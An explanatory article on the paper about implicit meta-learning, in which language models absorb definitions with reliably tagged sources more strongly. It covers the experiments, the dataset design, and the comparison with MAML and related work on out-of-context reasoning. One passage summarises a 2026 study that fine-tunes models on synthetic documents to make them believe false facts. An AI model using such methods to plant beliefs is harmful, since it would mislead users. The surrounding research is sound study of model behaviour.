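# Egor Krasheninnikov on out-of-context meta-learning in language models

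## Egor Krasheninnikov, the paper and the ideas it builds on

Suppose a language model, a program that predicts text, trains on a Wikipedia page stating that the unknown word "bgn" means Charles Darwin and on a post from the message board 4chan stating that "qwe" means Marie Curie. If Wikipedia text has so far helped the model predict other text and 4chan text has not, then when the model later answers questions about the two words, it will tend to treat bgn as Darwin more readily than it treats qwe as Curie.

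*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), centers on the claim in its title. Wikipedia and 4chan serve only to illustrate a reliable and an unreliable source. The experiments replace them with random six-character strings, called tags, so any difference in how the model treats the tags must come from the authors' training and not from a reputation the model picked up earlier. The authors call the effect implicit meta-learning. It is odd because nothing in the new training data rewards the model for treating the two kinds of text differently. Each text is a bare definition, and the model becomes about equally good at predicting both kinds.

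### Egor Krasheninnikov's part in the work

Egor Krasheninnikov and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov are the paper's joint first authors. The paper lists Egor's affiliation as Cambridge. According to his homepage, Dmitrii is also at Cambridge, doing a doctorate in machine learning and working on AI safety with David Krueger and Rich Turner.

According to the contributions statement at the end of the paper, the clearest record of his work, Egor Krasheninnikov built most of the infrastructure for training and evaluating the language models. He also helped create the dataset, run the experiments and write the text. The October 2023 version lists among his contributions several of the additional language-model experiments, which vary the conditions of the main test. The infrastructure is the code that trains a model on the prepared texts and then scores its answers to questions. The main experiment relies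 heavily on this code because it runs twenty times, each time with newly drawn random strings and a new division of the data, and is repeated on models of several sizes. The code and data are public.

Dmitrii Krasheninnikov led the project, ran most of the language-model experiments and wrote most of the paper. Bruno Mlodozeniec built and ran an experiment on images. Tegan Maharaj, at the University of Toronto, helped substantially rewrite the paper to make it easier to follow. David Krueger advised the project. By the authors' account, he "initially harbored a vague notion for the project", which he and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov then turned into a workable experiment.

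Egor Krasheninnikov appears to have published no separate statement of his views on the subject, so the paper's arguments are best credited to all its authors jointly. An online bibliography, *Egor Krasheninnikov*, lists two further conference papers under that name, both from 2020. One is on predicting students' academic outcomes and the other is on a recommender system for academic supervisors. The listing does not show whether their author is the Cambridge researcher.

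### Three names for one effect

The paper changed its title twice before it was published at ICML, and the earlier versions use different terms for the same thing.

The work first appeared as *Out-of-Context Meta-Learning in Large Language Models* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger, 2023) at a workshop of ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. The term "out-of-context" contrasts with "in-context" learning, in which a model picks something up from its prompt. The workshop paper already made the main claim that models may more readily absorb text that is, or merely appears to be, broadly useful, such as true statements or text from authoritative sources. It also gave two candidate explanations, one about how models store knowledge in their parameters and one about the training procedure.

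A preprint followed in October 2023, and a version of it went to a workshop at that year's NeurIPS conference. Mlodozeniec had joined by then, and the abstract now reported a computer vision result alongside the results on text. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Meta- (out-of-Context) Learning in Neural Networks*, called the effect "meta-out-of-context learning", or meta-OCL. The longer name distinguishes it from plain out-of-context learning, in which a model uses separate training texts to answer a question whose prompt does not contain them. Meta-OCL is a change in how strongly the model absorbs later training texts.

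The phrase "implicit meta-learning" arrived with the May 2024 version of the paper, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues presented as a poster at ICML in Vienna that July. This version added Maharaj as an author and included new experiments with probes, simple classifiers that test whether a model's internal activations carry a given piece of information. It also mostly replaced "variable" with "alias" as the term for the random string that stands in for a person's name.

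In a July 2024 post under the same title as the paper, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov explains the last renaming. He and his co-authors had coined "out-of-context learning" for a model's use, at test time, of the meaning of its training data, but he says many people found the term confusing. As an example, he reports that NeurIPS rejected the paper although all the reviewers had voted to accept it. This is one author's account, and he does not quote the conference's reasons, so it is hard to judge how much the terminology contributed to the rejection. He says the old term "stuck around in parts of the community", and the ICML paper still uses it once, to mark the contrast with in-context learning.

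### How a language model learns from text

The finding is about how a training text affects a model, and it is surprising given what the model is trained to do.

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its parameters are the numbers that determine this calculation. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, the largest of which is GPT-3. The main experiment on implicit meta-learning uses a 2.8-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of openly available language models.

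Training adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts its training texts better. The measure of failure is the loss. For a text made of tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, the next-token loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds about 0.7 to the loss; a token to which it gave one in a hundred adds about 4.6.

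The loss on the sentence "bgn means Charles Darwin" falls when the model gives "Charles Darwin" a higher probability after "bgn means". It doesn't measure whether the model can answer questions about when bgn was born or what bgn did for a living. A model could bring the loss close to zero by memorising the string and still fail to answer that bgn was a naturalist. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measure whether a model internalizes a text, which they define as treating its content as true when answering related questions later.

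To lower the loss, the training program computes its gradient, which gives for every parameter the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. It then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(\theta),$$

with $\alpha$ setting the size of the step. In practice each step uses a batch, a group of training texts whose gradients the program averages. Krasheninnikov and colleagues use batches of 256 texts in their standard setup, and the size of the batch turns out to matter for the strength of their effect. Researchers call the procedure stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, because chance decides which texts share a batch. The authors mostly use a variant of it, Adafactor.

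Training on any text changes the same parameters, so a step that makes one sentence more probable also shifts the model's predictions elsewhere, for better or worse. These side effects are how a definition in one training text can change the model's answer to a question that isn't in that text. The size of the side effect depends on the parameters' values before the step, so two models could learn the sentence about bgn equally well and then give completely different answers about bgn.

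Training usually has two parts. Pre-training on a huge, varied collection of text gives the model its general knowledge, including facts about Darwin. Fine-tuning then trains it on a smaller, chosen dataset, which Brown and colleagues say typically contains thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of one task. The paper on implicit meta-learning describes fine-tuning in two stages. Stage 1 uses tagged definitions together with questions and answers that confirm some of the definitions and contradict others. Stage 2 uses only definitions of new aliases. Both stages use the ordinary next-token loss.

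### Learning to learn

A model can also learn something without any change to its parameters. Brown and colleagues made this well known under the name in-context learning. They placed an instruction in GPT-3's prompt, often with worked examples (typically 10 to 100 in what they call the few-shot setting), and let the model continue the text. With the same parameters throughout, GPT-3 correctly answered 64.3% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% in the few-shot setting. It could also use a made-up word in a sentence after a single definition in the prompt, which comes close to the case of bgn. But GPT-3 retains nothing of that definition once it is removed from the prompt, whereas a definition in a training text changes the parameters and has to affect the model's answers later, when the prompt contains only a question.

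Brown and colleagues describe in-context learning as a product of meta-learning, or learning to learn. Meta-learning has an outer loop, a longer course of training that makes a system good at adapting, and an inner loop, in which the system adapts to something new. For GPT-3, the outer loop is pre-training and the inner loop is reading the prompt. Brown and colleagues leave open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or only recognises one seen in training, and they use "meta-learning" to cover both possibilities.

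The best-known method with the two loops built in is MAML, introduced by Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. It looks for starting parameters $\theta$ from which one or a few gradient steps, on a handful of examples, give good results on a new task. The inner loop draws a set of tasks and computes, for each task $i$ with loss $L_i$, the parameters that one ordinary gradient step would produce, $\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_i(\theta)$. The outer loop checks how well those adapted parameters do on fresh examples of the same tasks and moves the starting parameters to improve that result, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta_i')$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the step sizes of the two loops.

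MAML is explicit meta-learning because its outer step differentiates through the inner step to minimise the loss after learning. Krasheninnikov and colleagues claim to have found a similar outcome without an objective that explicitly targets it. They argue that after Stage 1, the parameters are at a point from which ordinary gradient steps on definitions with the reliable tag lead to more internalization than steps on definitions with the unreliable tag.

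| | Outer loop | Inner loop | Do parameters change in the inner loop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | Minimises the loss that remains after a gradient step on each task | One or a few gradient steps on examples of a new task | Yes |
| In-context learning in GPT-3 | Ordinary next-token training on a large text collection | Reading instructions and examples in the prompt | No |
| Implicit meta-learning | Ordinary next-token training on definitions, questions and answers (Stage 1) | Gradient steps on new definitions (Stage 2) | Yes |

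Implicit meta-learning combines ordinary next-token training, as in GPT-3, with adaptation through gradient steps, as in MAML. The paper justifies the term "meta-learning" by considering which updates would have improved the model's predictions. In Stage 1, the reliable tag went with definitions that fitted the questions and answers. If Stage 2 had contained similar questions and answers, a model that absorbed the reliably tagged definitions more strongly would have predicted them better. Stage 2 contains none, but the model still updates as if it did. Krasheninnikov and his coauthors say that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first unambiguous demonstration of such an effect arising from standard SGD-based training.

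The label "meta-learning" is debatable. MAML has an explicit objective for its outer loop, and a researcher can check whether training achieved it. Implicit meta-learning has no such objective, so researchers can recognise it only by its result, a gap between answers about two groups of definitions. A sceptic may call that gap ordinary generalization from Stage 1 to Stage 2. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov concedes part of this when he lists as an open question whether the effect can be described more formally and distinguished from "more 'mundane' forms of generalization".

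## Internalizing a fact from separate training texts

Krasheninnikov and colleagues explain "internalize" with a false sentence, "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". If a model trained on this sentence has internalized it, the model will suggest travelling to Rome when asked how to get to the Eiffel Tower from London. Otherwise it will suggest Paris.

Internalization here describes how the model answers questions, without implying that it believes anything. It can be partial, since a model may answer some questions as if the tower stood in Rome and others as if it stood in Paris. Krasheninnikov and his coauthors give no formal definition, and they list this as a limitation because it makes internalization hard to study outside their own tests. Instead, they measure how often the model correctly answers new questions about an alias and how often it can name the person the alias stands for.

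The Eiffel Tower example is a case of out-of-context learning because the sentence about Rome is not in the prompt. The October 2023 preprint also uses the term for a more specific finding, that models rely more on the true definitions in their training data than on the false ones when answering questions.

### Reading, reciting and inferring

A correct answer doesn't reveal how the model arrived at it. Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, illustrate this with Pangolin, a fictitious chatbot that answers every question in German and comes from a fictitious company called Latent AI. A language model imitating Pangolin could produce the same German reply in three ways:

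- The prompt tells the model to answer in German, and the model follows the instruction. This is in-context learning.
- The prompt exactly matches a fine-tuning example that ended in a German reply, and the model recites the reply from memory.
- The prompt asks how Latent AI's chatbot would respond. The model has trained on texts stating that Latent AI makes Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German, and it puts the two together.

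Berglund and his coauthors call the last case out-of-context reasoning, a term they took from Krasheninnikov and colleagues. By their definition, a model reasons out of context when a training document $d$ influences its answer to a prompt $x$, and $d$ and $x$ are related in a way that only a sophisticated understanding of both would reveal. They exclude answers for which the model first writes out its intermediate steps, since a person could monitor those steps by reading them. They acknowledge that the definition is loose, because they do not define "sophisticated understanding" and almost everything a language model does fits the description to some degree.

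Questions about aliases are an easy case under this definition. A question about the alias xyz and the definition of xyz both contain the string "xyz", so the model doesn't have to discover a hidden connection between them. But the definition of xyz doesn't contain the answer. If xyz is defined as Cleopatra and the question is what xyz did for a living, the model must use the definition to link xyz to Cleopatra, and what it learned in pre-training to link Cleopatra to "queen".

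### Building the dataset

The experiment needs people the model has already learned about, questions that are hard to answer without knowing who those people are, and a way to hide their identities.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues take the people from the Cross-Verified Database, which holds basic facts about 2.23 million notable individuals. They drop names with unusual characters and keep the 2,000 men and 2,000 women who rank highest on a measure of Wikipedia readership from 2015 to 2018. Choosing famous people makes it more likely that the model learned about them in pre-training. Each person gets six questions, on gender, date of birth, date of death, region, occupation and nationality.

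Krasheninnikov and his coauthors worry about two ways in which the data could make the definition useless. First, a question can contain its own answer. Anyone who knows when Apple announced the iPhone 4s can say when "nml" announced it, without knowing that nml is Steve Jobs. None of the six questions has this problem. Second, the answer to one question can identify the person for all the others. A training text with abc's birth date as 20 July 356 BC practically identifies abc as Alexander the Great. The researchers therefore replace years before 1900 with the century and years from 1900 to 1999 with the decade, and leave later years unchanged. One date can still narrow down another, because a person born in the 18th century must have died in the 18th or 19th. The researchers are not sure that making the dates less precise was necessary.

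To hide the identities, Krasheninnikov and his coauthors replace each name in the questions with a random five-character alias, shortened to three characters in their examples. A definition then links the alias to a person, using a tag, the alias and the name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". They avoid the word "define" because the model already learned how definitions work in pre-training. Thecoauthors' method also works with a more natural wording, in which the tag is followed by "According to many texts, xyz refers to Cleopatra".

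Each definition is a separate training text, and so is each question with its answer. Krasheninnikov and colleagues pad each text to 64 tokens rather than joining several short texts into one long sequence. If a definition and a question about the same alias were in one sequence, the model could read the definition while predicting the answer, and the experiment would measure in-context learning.

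They randomly assign 70% of the people to Stage 1 and divide them into four groups. One group has true definitions, which name the person the questions are about and always carry the reliable tag. Another has false definitions, which name someone else and always carry the unreliable tag. The other two groups have no definitions, and the questions use aliases in one and real names in the other. They train on five of each person's six questions and hold out one, chosen at random, for the test. The counts below are calculated from the reported shares.

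| Stage 1 group | People | Definitions | Training questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alias with a true definition (reliable tag) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Alias with a false definition (unreliable tag) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Alias without a definition | 400 | 0 | 2,000 | 400 |
| Real name, no definition | 400 | 0 | 2,000 | 400 |
| Total | 2,800 | 2,000 | 14,000 | 2,800 |

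The model therefore trains on 16,000 texts, one in eight of which is a definition. It goes through them 20 times in batches of 256, for about 1,250 parameter updates. Each definition appears only 20 times, always in the same words. The remaining 1,200 people do not appear in Stage 1. Most of them appear in Stage 2, and the rest provide a baseline because their aliases never appear in training.

Krasheninnikov and his coauthors also built a second dataset of the same design from the knowledge base T-REx. It covers about 6,900 books, films and other creative works, with four questions about each. The questions ask for only the first names of authors, directors and composers, since full names could reveal which work is meant.

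### One true and one false definition

The paper's example has one alias of each kind. For xyz, the training texts include the reliable tag followed by "xyz Cleopatra". Separate texts contain questions about what xyz did, when xyz was born and where xyz lived, with the answers "queen", "1st century BC" and "Egypt", which all fit Cleopatra. A model that links xyz to Cleopatra can predict these answers better, so internalizing the definition helps lower its training loss.

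For abc, the training texts include the unreliable tag followed by "abc Socrates". The questions and answers describe a king who lived in the UK and died in the 19th century. They all concern the same real person, possibly George III, but do not fit Socrates, so a model that relies on the definition will predict the answers less accurately.

At test time the prompt contains one question that the model has not seen in training, such as when abc was born. Krasheninnikov and his colleagues count an answer as correct if it fits the person the questions are about. If that person is George III, the correct answer is the 18th century. A model that takes abc to be Socrates would answer "5th century BC" and be marked wrong. For xyz, the definition and the questions are about the same person, so a model that relies on the definition will tend to be right.

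A model can do quite well on such questions without any definition, because the answers "queen", "1st century BC" and "Egypt" suggest a lot about when xyz died and whether xyz was a woman. The groups without definitions therefore provide a baseline for measuring how much a definition adds.

### What Stage 1 shows

Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on each of 20 random draws of this data. They measured exact match, the share of questions for which the generated answer equals one of the accepted answers.

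The model scores higher on aliases with true definitions than on aliases without definitions. This is expected, because internalizing a true definition helps the model with the training questions about the same alias. The result still establishes that out-of-context learning occurs. The test prompt contains only the question, and both groups have the same number of training questions per alias, so the advantage must come from definitions the model saw in other texts.

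Aliases with false definitions score slightly lower than aliases without definitions, which Krasheninnikov and his coauthors find "a bit surprising". The model has five correct answers about abc and a tag that has been wrong every time, so it would do better to ignore the definition. They conclude that a definition's usefulness for predicting other texts can't be the only reason a model internalizes it. Training on the definition itself probably contributes. To predict "Socrates" after "abc", the model has to store some link between the two, and part of that link seems to carry over into its answers.

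The caption of the corresponding plot in the ICML version seems to disagree with the text, because it places both tagged groups above the baseline. The caption and the text can both be right, because the paper's table of data groups uses "baseline" for the people with real names and the aliases that the model never saw, not for the aliases without definitions. An alias with a false definition still has five correct answers in training, which should be enough for the model to do better on it than on an alias it has never seen. If "baseline" in the caption refers to the aliases without definitions, the caption contradicts the text, and the text is the better guide because it states the comparison explicitly.

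The two baselines show how much of the score has nothing to do with definitions:

- **Never-seen aliases.** The model scores well above zero on aliases that appear nowhere in its fine-tuning data. Some questions are in effect multiple choice. Half the people in the dataset are men, so a model that always answers "male" gets half the gender questions right, which alone yields about 8% exact match over all six questions (arithmetic). "King" is also a decent guess for the occupation of a stranger when the data contain so much royalty.
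- **Real names.** When the questions keep the person's name, the model scores higher than on aliases without definitions, but the gap is smaller than the authors expected. Five answers about an unnamed person therefore tell the model a good deal about the sixth.

Because many answers can be guessed, the differences between the groups understate how strongly a definition links an alias to a name. The entity attribution test avoids this problem by asking the model for the name of xyz, who xyz is, or what xyz means or stands for. No such question occurs in training. For aliases with false definitions, the answer scored as correct is the person named in the definition, so for abc it is Socrates. The model still gives the defined name more often for true definitions than for false ones, and the gap is substantially larger than on the ordinary questions, probably partly because a name is much harder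 to guess than a gender.

When asked to name the person behind the questions about abc, the model scores zero throughout. Five answers about a 19th-century British king help it answer a sixth question about him, but they don't enable it to name him.

Memorization cannot explain the gap between the two tagged groups, because the model's training loss is nearly the same for true and false definitions, and for questions about the two groups. The gap appears only on questions the model has not seen, where internalization should matter.

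All these comparisons use averages over the 20 draws of strings and groups, and the confidence intervals are narrow, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance in the drawing. But every draw used the same pre-trained model and the same 4,000 people, so the repetitions don't show whether the result holds for other models or data.

### Putting the definitions in the prompt

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also ran a control in which they put each definition directly before the questions about its alias, both in training and at test time. They fine-tuned the model only on the Stage 1 groups and then tested it on new aliases.

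The model learns to rely on definitions with the reliable tag and to ignore those with the unreliable tag, including definitions of new aliases. As in the effect named in the paper's title, it treats new definitions differently depending on their tags. But here it has learned a rule for reading prompts. It never trains on the new aliases and stores nothing about them, so without the definition in the prompt it could not tell that bgn means Darwin.

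The control therefore separates two things a model could learn from Stage 1: how to use a tagged definition that it can see, and how strongly a tagged definition should change its parameters. Only the second is implicit meta-learning, and the authors report no such effect in the control. So to show implicit meta-learning, a gap between the tags must appear when the definitions are absent from the test prompt, as they are in the main experiment.

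Later work on false facts suggests that the two routes also differ in how well the resulting answers withstand challenges. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests a method that fine-tunes a model on synthetic news articles, textbook passages and other documents, each with the relevant fact stated in the prompt. The model thereby learns to act on whatever facts a prompt contains. This works better than stating a false fact in the prompt of an ordinary model. But the fine-tuned models back down when a user challenges them over several turns, and they do so more than models trained on documents about the fact with nothing in the prompt. Each of these comparison models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact, so the amount of exposure may explain part of the difference.

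### Inferring what no text states

A definition states outright who xyz is. Later work on out-of-context reasoning often removes that statement and tests whether a model can infer the fact from indirect evidence.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues call this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). In their formal description, a hidden fact $z$ determines a set of training documents $D \sim \varphi_T(z)$ and a set of test questions $Q \sim \varphi_E(z)$, where $\varphi_T$ and $\varphi_E$ are the procedures that generate them. The questions differ in form from the documents, and a model can answer them well only if it has learned $z$. The test prompt includes none of the documents. In the alias experiment, $z$ would be the fact that xyz is Cleopatra, which the definition would state directly.

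Treutlein and colleagues' best-known task gives Paris the name "City 50337". The training texts state only the distance and direction between City 50337 and known cities, with some noise added to the distances. All the known cities are at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no nearby city reveals the location. The researchers fine-tuned ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on five hidden cities at once, with 5,045 texts about each. They then asked which city and country City 50337 was and what people eat there. To rule out lucky guesses, they compared the probability the models assigned to the right answer with the probability they assigned to that same answer when asked about the other hidden cities. The models consistently beat this baseline.

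Pythia, by contrast, never named the king behind abc. The two results are compatible because the models differ, and Treutlein and colleagues gave theirs about a thousand times as many clues per hidden fact. Their method isn't dependable either. In another task, a model had to write down an unknown function after training on its inputs and outputs, and it failed to learn some of the functions.

They also tested GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning by putting up to 200 of the training documents in its prompt. On average it did worse this way on all five tasks, and it essentially failed on three, including the cities task. This makes it unlikely that the fine-tuned models recall their training examples and work out the city at test time, and it suggests that they infer that the city is Paris during training. The comparison doesn't show that training is generally better, because the researchers chose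 the tasks to bring out what training can do, did not tune the prompts, and did not let the model reason step by step. In their preliminary tests, GPT-4 did better with the documents in its prompt.

In a third form, the model infers a cause from behaviour. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) test whether a model can use facts from earlier training to infer the best explanation for what it observes. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. None of the training texts included examples of the chatbots' replies. The researchers then showed the model a conversation in the style of one chatbot and asked the model for its name.

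With at least one German reply in the prompt, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, up from 49% with no examples. It did not identify the other two chatbots, and with Axolotl's replies in the prompt it was less likely to call itself Axolotl than with no examples. GPT-4o mini did not identify any of the three.

In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues fine-tuned the models on replies in which a growing share of words began with vowels. After four rounds, half the words produced by the GPT-4o model trained on the descriptions began with vowels. A model not trained on them took seven rounds to reach the same share. The model trained on the descriptions at first became more likely to call itself Axolotl, but this faded as training continued. The researchers suggest that it may have forgotten the descriptions.

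The term "out-of-context reasoning" now covers more than learning facts. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) applies it to a model that trains on insecure code and then describes its own code as insecure, and to one that trains on 19th-century bird names and then answers questions in general as if it lived in that century. In these cases, no single training text serves as a definition. The term applies to both them and the alias experiment because the answers draw on training texts missing from the prompt, so the shared label is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

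Imran and colleagues also suggest reading implicit meta-learning as abduction, in which the model infers which sources are reliable from whether other training texts confirm or contradict their claims. They did not test this reading on the alias data. Stage 1 alone cannot confirm it, because the reliable tag and true definitions always occur together in that stage. A model may favour the definition of xyz because its tag has usually been right, or merely because the definition agrees with the five answers about xyz. Distinguishing these explanations requires new aliases that have tagged definitions but no answers to confirm or contradict them.

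## Implicit meta-learning: learning which new texts to absorb

Stage 2 tests whether a tag's past reliability matters when no answers confirm or contradict the definitions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues continue training the same model on definitions of new aliases for people who did not appear in Stage 1.

### Definitions that differ only in their tag

In the ICML version of the experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues use 320 definitions for each of three tags: the reliable and unreliable tags from Stage 1, and a new tag, which is a random string that the model did not see in Stage 1. These 960 definitions cover 960 of the 1,200 people held back from Stage 1, which leaves 240 for the baseline of never-seen aliases. The October 2023 preprint has a simpler Stage 2, with 400 definitions for each of the two old tags and no new tag.

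Stage 2 is very short. At a batch size of 256, the 960 definitions fill three batches and part of a fourth. The model goes through them ten times, which makes about 40 parameter updates, compared with about 1,250 in Stage 1. Each batch is a random mix of texts, so a typical update draws on definitions with all three tags. A gap between the tags therefore can't come from training the model on one kind of definition earlier, for longer or with larger steps.

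All the Stage 2 definitions count as true, including those with the unreliable tag, although every Stage 1 definition with that tag was false. In Stage 1, a definition was true if it named the person the training questions were about. Stage 2 has no training questions, so "true" there means only that a test answer counts as correct if it fits the person named in the definition.

The choice makes the scores comparable, because a model that absorbed definitions with both tags equally well would score equally well on both groups. If the researchers had scored the unreliably tagged aliases against some other person, a model that relied on those definitions would have been marked wrong, so the two groups' scores would have differed even if the model had absorbed both kinds of definition equally well.

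The paper's illustration uses the two aliases from the Wikipedia and 4chan example. The model trains on the reliable tag followed by "bgn Darwin" and on the unreliable tag followed by "qwe Curie". Before Stage 2, it answers "king" when asked what bgn or qwe did. After Stage 2, it answers "scientist" for bgn but still "king" for qwe, although "scientist" would be correct for both. The real result is a difference between averages over hundreds of aliases, so it is less clear-cut.

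### The model's answers after Stage 2

For the test, Krasheninnikov and colleagues ask all six questions about each person, which gives 1,920 questions per tag. They score the model after every pass through the data. The model has never seen the new alias strings before Stage 2, so any difference between the groups must develop during that stage's ten passes.

The model gives more correct answers about aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag than about aliases whose definitions had the unreliable one. The authors call this the most interesting result of their paper. It holds on average over the 20 runs, again with narrow confidence intervals. Since the strings change from run to run, the result can't depend on an accidental property of one string, such as a resemblance to a common word.

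The gap is larger on entity attribution, where the model has to name the person behind an alias, and it appears on all four versions of the question. As in Stage 1, the gap is probably larger partly because a name is harder to guess than a gender or a century. The ordinary questions also require an extra step. To say when bgn died, the model has to get from bgn to Darwin and then from Darwin to the 19th century, and it can fail at either step.

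Entity attribution also has a weakness, because the correct answer is a name that appeared right next to the alias in training. A model could produce it by associating the two strings, without treating the definition as true more broadly. That association alone can't answer the ordinary questions, since the word "scientist" doesn't appear in the definition of bgn. The gap appears on both tests, each of which covers a weakness of the other.

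### Equal training losses

Krasheninnikov and colleagues report that within each stage the training losses for all the definitions are essentially identical. As in Stage 1, these losses count against the idea that the model simply memorized the reliably tagged definitions better. If it had memorized "bgn Darwin" better than "qwe Curie", it would give "Darwin" a higher probability after the reliable tag and bgn than it gives "Curie" after the unreliable tag and qwe, so its loss on the first definition would be lower. The model completes both kinds of definition about equally well, but it makes more use of the reliably tagged ones when it answers questions.

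This evidence is good but not conclusive, because the loss on a definition covers the alias as well as the name, and the alias is unpredictable. Any of 320 new aliases may follow the reliable tag, so even a model that has memorized every definition perfectly will have an average loss of at least $\ln 320 \approx 5.8$ on the alias. If a model gave the right name a probability of 0.9 for one tag and 0.7 for the other, its losses on the name would be about 0.11 and 0.36, a difference that would be easy to overlook next to 5.8. Nearly equal losses therefore rule out a large difference in memorization but not a small one.

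The loss also measures how well the model predicts the name when the tag is present, but the test questions contain no tag. A model might link qwe to Curie only when the unreliable tag comes first, and link bgn to Darwin regardless of what comes first. It would then have equal losses on the two definitions but answer the test questions about them differently. This would hardly be a rival explanation, since the model would still have learned something different from each kind of definition because of what the tags went with in Stage 1.

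### Four conditions for the effect

The design of Stage 2 suggests conditions that any experiment must meet before a gap between two groups of texts can count as implicit meta-learning. Each condition rules out a more ordinary cause of the gap.

| Condition | How Stage 2 meets it | What could produce the gap otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned the cue in earlier training | Tags are random strings that acquire a record only in Stage 1 | A reputation from pre-training, or a quirk of the string |
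| The new texts differ only in the cue | Same format, number and repetitions, with people assigned at random | One group of texts is clearer, more frequent or about better-known people |
| No training question rewards use of the new texts | Stage 2 contains only definitions | Absorbing one group lowers the training loss directly |
| The test prompt omits the cue | The prompt contains a question about the alias, with neither tag nor definition | The model applies a rule for reading prompts |

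Stage 1 by itself fails two of these conditions, because its definitions differ in whether they are true as well as in their tags, and training on its questions rewards the model for absorbing the true ones. The control experiment with definitions in the prompt fails the last condition.

Real text is unlikely to meet the second condition. Wikipedia articles and 4chan posts differ in length, style and subject, and web pages may repeat the contents of an article many times. A model that remembered more from Wikipedia might do so for any of these reasons. The experiment therefore needs artificial definitions, so it can't show how much the effect contributes to what a model learns from ordinary text.

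Krasheninnikov and colleagues also trained on the Stage 1 and Stage 2 data together, in a single stage of 20 passes, and found a gap about as large. They consider this version less clean because the model learns how reliable each tag is while it is training on the new definitions, and nobody knows how the two processes interact. This matters for the first condition, since they separated the stages to isolate a change in how the model learns.

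### How far the comparison with MAML holds

Krasheninnikov and colleagues claim that their model meta-learns "in the exact same sense as canonical works" such as MAML, which trains a model's starting parameters so that it can learn a new task in a few gradient steps. This claim covers several similarities, some better supported than others.

Both inner loops consist of gradient steps on the parameters. Each Stage 2 definition is a separate training text, so the model can carry information from one definition to the next, or from the definitions to the test, only through its parameters.

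Earlier training also changes the effect of later steps, as it does in MAML. This inference is fairly secure because the tags are assigned at random. Without Stage 1, the reliable and unreliable tags would be interchangeable strings, and the average gap between them over many draws would be zero, so the gap must come from Stage 1. In his summary of the paper, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov treats this effect on later training as the surprising part. A model might learn in Stage 1 that one tag means something like "is" and the other "isn't", but it could apply those meanings to definitions in a prompt without changing how it updates on new ones.

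The similarity is looser for tasks. Finn and colleagues treat whole tasks as training examples. The training procedure in Stage 1 doesn't divide its data into tasks, though one can describe it that way, with each alias as a task, its definition as the material for adaptation and its questions as the check. The procedure shuffles definitions and questions together, and a definition shares a batch with at least one of its own five questions only about 8% of the time (a calculated figure). Otherwise the definition and its questions fall into separate updates, in random order.

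The largest difference is in the outer loop. MAML minimises the loss after adaptation, which requires taking a gradient through a gradient. Meta-learning doesn't always need this calculation. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) analyses methods that avoid it, including the paper's own method, Reptile. Reptile repeatedly picks a task, trains the model on it and moves the starting parameters towards the trained ones. It uses only ordinary gradients, as Stage 1 does, but it still has an outer step, designed to find a good starting point for new tasks. Stage 1 has no such step. It lowers the loss on each batch at the current parameters, without measuring how much a definition helped with questions about its alias.

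MAML and Stage 1 also differ in what they improve. A model trained with MAML learns a new task from fewer examples. Stage 1 changes how much the model's answers later depend on reliably tagged definitions, but it doesn't appear to make those definitions faster to learn, since the losses are nearly equal. The change doesn't help in Stage 2, where every definition is true and a model that discounts those with the unreliable tag loses correct information. The effect can still count as meta-learning, because any learned habit can do harm when new material breaks the old pattern. Finn and colleagues test MAML on new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks, whereas in Stage 2 the unreliable tag no longer marks false definitions, and the model can't tell this from the training data.

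The phrase "exact same sense" is accurate for the inner loop, where parameters change in response to new data, but too strong for the outer loop. Krasheninnikov and colleagues are more careful in the October 2023 preprint, where they write that it is "as if" the network expected definitions with the reliable tag to be more useful for reducing future training loss. They describe the result well without claiming to know what produces it.

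### Another meaning of "implicit meta-learning"

The term "implicit meta-learning" already had another meaning when Krasheninnikov and his co-authors adopted it in 2024. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) uses it for a network that adapts within a single sequence while its parameters stay fixed.

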